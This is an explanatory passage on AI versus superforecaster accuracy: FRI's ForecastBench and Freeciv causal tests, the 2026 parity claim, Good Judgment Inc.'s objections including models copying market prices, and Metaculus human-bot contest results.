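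Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead people about cause and effect. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the American economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue, so their victory would predict hard times without causing them. One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances, and see whether the forecast still changes when only the winner differs. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for AI. Nobody could check the answers directly, though, because each election happens only once and has one winner.

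FRI works around this by using a computer game. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations compete for territory and technology. They gave AI models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns, such as how many cities a civilisation would have at turn 240. To test causal forecasts, they copied the saved game, changed one thing and continued the game from there. In one version they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 extra gold.

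All nine models in the main comparison made better forecasts of the altered game, on average, when they knew about the change. The improvements in Brier score were modest, between 0.013 and 0.062, even though a forecast made without knowing about the change should be easy to beat. A separate test of another model, Claude Opus 4.5, is harder to reconcile with this result. A meaningless "if" clause left its Brier score almost the same, at 0.165 against 0.169, but telling it about the switch to a republic worsened the score to 0.360. Opus was evidently responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if", but it seems to have responded badly.

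The models also struggled with ordinary questions about the game. Their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, the latter worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They could read the reports almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in forecasting. They also greatly underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. At the longest ranges, about half of the civilisations' treasuries ended up below a level that the model had given only a 10% chance of falling below. However, these were older models, and GPT-5.1 did best of them on the yes-or-no questions.

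Lee and colleagues describe the causal tests as demonstrations, and warn that skill at a game with fixed rules and simple computer opponents may not carry over to a world of people who adapt. They next propose replaying the same starting position many times with different random events. They could then compare a forecast of 1% with how often the event happens, which no one can do for a real catastrophe.

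## How does the institute relate to Good Judgment Inc.?

FRI and Good Judgment Inc. (GJI) are separate organisations that Tetlock helped to found. GJI grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and companies, while FRI does research and publishes its results. In July 2026 FRI reported that several AI systems probably forecast as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own benchmark, and GJI publicly replied that the comparison was unfair to people.

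### One co-founder, two kinds of work

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists Tetlock, FRI's president, as an author affiliated with FRI and the University of Pennsylvania, but not GJI. Neither organisation mentioned him in its posts about the dispute, or said whether he still has a role or a financial interest in GJI. A financial interest would give him a reason to resist the July result, since GJI's business depends on superforecasters being hard to match.

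FRI needs superforecasters as a human standard, so it hires them for its studies, including 39 for ForecastBench. GJI's April 2026 critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, calls FRI's staff "our colleagues" but says GJI was not involved in designing the study.

The same critique describes how GJI works for clients. Even a basic order includes at least 16 superforecasters on each question, who revise their forecasts as news arrives, and "red teams" who look for flaws in the group's reasoning. Clients usually want probabilities for several outcomes or for a range of values, with the reasons behind them. GJI also helps them decide what to ask.

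GJI has also done some work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, FRI's main funder, paid GJI to review the danger from power-seeking AI, meaning AI systems that try to gain resources or influence that people did not intend them to have.

### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

Every two weeks FRI releases 500 questions about future events, so no AI model can have seen the answers in its training data. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates and public statistics. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain month than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

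The human forecasts date from July 2024. Each superforecaster received 20 questions, drawn at random from a set of 200, and had nine days to answer them. Karger and colleagues scored the group's median forecast on each question and found an average Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better. The median forecast of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

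AI models have been answering different questions since then, and a raw Brier score looks better when the questions are easy. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe FRI's solution, the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For market questions, they measure difficulty by how wrong the market was. If the market gave an event an 80% chance and it didn't happen, the market's squared error is 0.64. A forecaster who said 70% has an error of 0.49, which is still poor, but she gets credit for beating the market by 0.15. If the market gave an event a 95% chance and it happened, a forecaster who said 90% has an error of only 0.01, but she loses a little because she did slightly worse than the market.

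Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty statistically from how well different forecasters did on them. It links old questions to new ones through models that answered several sets. The method is reasonable, but the comparison is indirect. GPT-4.5, for example, answered none of the questions that the superforecasters had.

On the adjusted scale, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101. The superforecasters scored 0.081. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, AI would catch up with the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

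### What did FRI report in July 2026?

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, FRI announced that AI had probably caught up four months before that central estimate. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

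FRI tested whether each system could be as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. This means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally good, luck alone would put the superforecasters at least this far ahead about 41% of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out luck.

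None of this proves that the two are equal. If an AI system trailed by 2 points with a standard error of 2 points, the p-value would be about 0.16, much like xAI's. But the 95% interval would run from roughly 6 points behind to 2 points ahead, so the system could be equal, slightly better or much worse. A smaller, noisier study would make a difference even harder to detect. To show parity, FRI would have to say in advance what gap is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

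The size of the gap is better evidence than the p-values. By the autumn the superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI systems 68.8, according to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Those figures use FRI's newer Brier Index, which converts a Brier score *B* into

100 × (1 − √*B*)

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 on this index, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Ordinary people scored 62.8, so the leading systems had closed nearly all of the gap between the public and the superforecasters. The leading systems and the superforecasters are probably about level on this benchmark, though either could be ahead.

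FRI cautioned in its post that the confidence intervals overlapped a lot and that the results fitted parity better than a victory for AI. It also reported that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time an AI system had done so. FRI gave more weight to those questions because they often require judgement about unusual events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up a lot of statistics, which AI does well.

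### Good Judgment's objections

GJI published its reply, *Not So Fast*, eight days later. It called FRI's social media announcement "clickbait" and complained that the baseline was two years old. AI developers can keep improving their systems, but the superforecasters get no second attempt.

FRI had listed this first among its caveats and said that the extrapolation "grows less reliable over time". So the two sides agree on the fact but disagree about how prominently FRI should have stated it. The age of the baseline also matters because good forecasters now use AI to find information and check their work, so a superforecaster in 2026 may well be more accurate than the same person was in 2024.

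FRI's index scores from different dates are not comparable. In April, GJI correctly pointed out that superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) traces the fall to the way FRI converts adjusted scores into the index, which depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions so far.

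GJI's complaint about teamwork is only partly right. It said in April that the superforecasters "did not work in teams", but about halfway through the nine days, FRI let them see each other's forecasts and reasons and discuss every question. GJI's July statement that they worked "largely alone, with minimal updating" is more accurate. They averaged about eight forecasts per question, half the minimum GJI's clients get, and they could not revise their answers over the following months. The Good Judgment Project had found that teams beat individuals, so a longer collaboration would probably have improved the human score.

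The 2024 exercise is still a decent test of whether AI can match skilled people who spend a few days on a problem, but a client choosing between an AI service and GJI's full process would need a different test.

GJI's objection to the questions is stronger. As examples of market questions, FRI had cited whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. GJI said these were dataset questions "in market clothing", since sports and climate records provide much of the answer. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled. The benchmark also has only yes-or-no questions, and most of those that have come due are short-term.

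GJI cited evidence from harder questions, a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. GJI says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, for instance, they gave it a 100% chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The comparison is relevant, but the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and GJI chose an example in which its own forecasters had done well. GJI also says that AI has not matched superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small.

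### Did the AI systems just copy the market?

FRI shows entrants the market price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. In October 2025 it reported that several models were repeating this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, where 1 would be a perfect match, and were identical to them on 26 of 122 questions. Markets are fairly accurate, so a model can score well by copying them, without any forecasting skill. GJI objected that FRI's July post did not mention the problem.

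Dominus then calculated what a system would score by copying market prices. In August, submitting the displayed price on every market question would have scored 70.9 on the index, and looking up the latest price would have scored 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so copying alone does not explain Cassi's result, though it explains why so many weaker systems look respectable. Of 527 entries with enough data, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and would have improved their scores by copying it.

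The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so both sides had any unfair advantage the prices gave. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

It is less certain that Cassi's system really beats the market. Tested individually, its lead has a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters' lead 0.017. But a few of the 527 entries will do well by luck, and neither lead is statistically significant after a standard correction for that. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because FRI and GJI had already singled them out. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the baseline from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi, because FRI singled out its system for having come top on much the same data.

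There is also very little human data. Only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had been settled by August, and those 57 determine half of their overall score.

The opposite complaint is that the benchmark is too hard on AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute shared its October 2025 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called aog pointed out that the institute was comparing one model with the median of a crowd. A crowd's median usually beats a typical member, as it did in the XPT, because individual errors partly cancel out. aog suggested that it would be fairer to compare one model with one superforecaster, or a group with a group. This was a good objection to the scores for GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

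### The argument over LEAP

The two organisations had already clashed over an FRI survey that asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. FRI published it in February 2026 as a round of LEAP, its regular panel on AI. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In its blog post, FRI called superforecasters "the most bullish group".

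Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that this left out what the forecasters thought a win would mean. According to FRI's full report, many of them expected AI to do well on questions with plenty of data but to struggle with geopolitics. Some superforecasters predicted an early win partly because they thought the benchmark favoured AI. One observed that with enough attempts, some system would eventually beat the human score by chance.

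GJI's objection was reasonable, since a reader of the blog post could easily have concluded that superforecasters expected AI to replace them by 2028. But the post did say that the significance of the milestone was "debated", so FRI had shortened the qualification rather than hidden it. Even the most bullish group may have been too cautious. AI systems roughly matched superforecasters within five months of the survey's publication, although they do not yet have a clear lead.

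Both organisations have something to gain from their side of the argument. GJI sells the work of people whom AI might replace at a much lower price. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. FRI gains attention and influence when people cite its benchmark. It has also begun to use AI to make its own forecasts, which will be more useful if people trust AI forecasters. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from a third party.

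### What happens when people and AI answer the same questions?

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of ForecastBench's problems. Ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same questions at about the same time. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it among themselves. Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it picks using a separate set of questions so that bots can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison.

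Metaculus scores a yes-or-no question by comparing the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
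| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was equivalent to the bots giving a 57% chance to outcomes that the professionals put at 70%. By summer 2026, the bots' equivalent figure was 69.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for that difference, so the professionals' lead could easily be luck.

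As with FRI's test, this doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In the spring contest, Metaculus calculated a 95% interval that ran from the bots being 4.87 points behind the professionals to 2.37 ahead, so a modest human advantage was still possible. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, nine professionals finished above every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

The contest nevertheless supports FRI's main conclusion. It also addresses some of GJI's objections, because the human forecasts are new, the forecasters can confer, and more than a third of the spring questions used to compare the teams asked for a number or a choice among several options. In July GJI had cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals were beating AI "by a large margin" in every contest. That was true of most earlier contests, but not of the one in spring 2026. Metaculus doesn't test GJI's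 full service, in which a larger team follows a client's question for months.

FRI promised a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values. In October Harford wrote that FRI was still gathering human forecasts, and by early December FRI had published no results. A new round would let FRI compare people and current AI systems on the same questions instead of relying on a long extrapolation from 2024, though many of the questions will take months to resolve.

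GJI expects the new round to "merely reset the clock" if FRI keeps the old design. It would prefer a continuing public contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions from governments and companies. It ended its July post by asking if there were "any takers".
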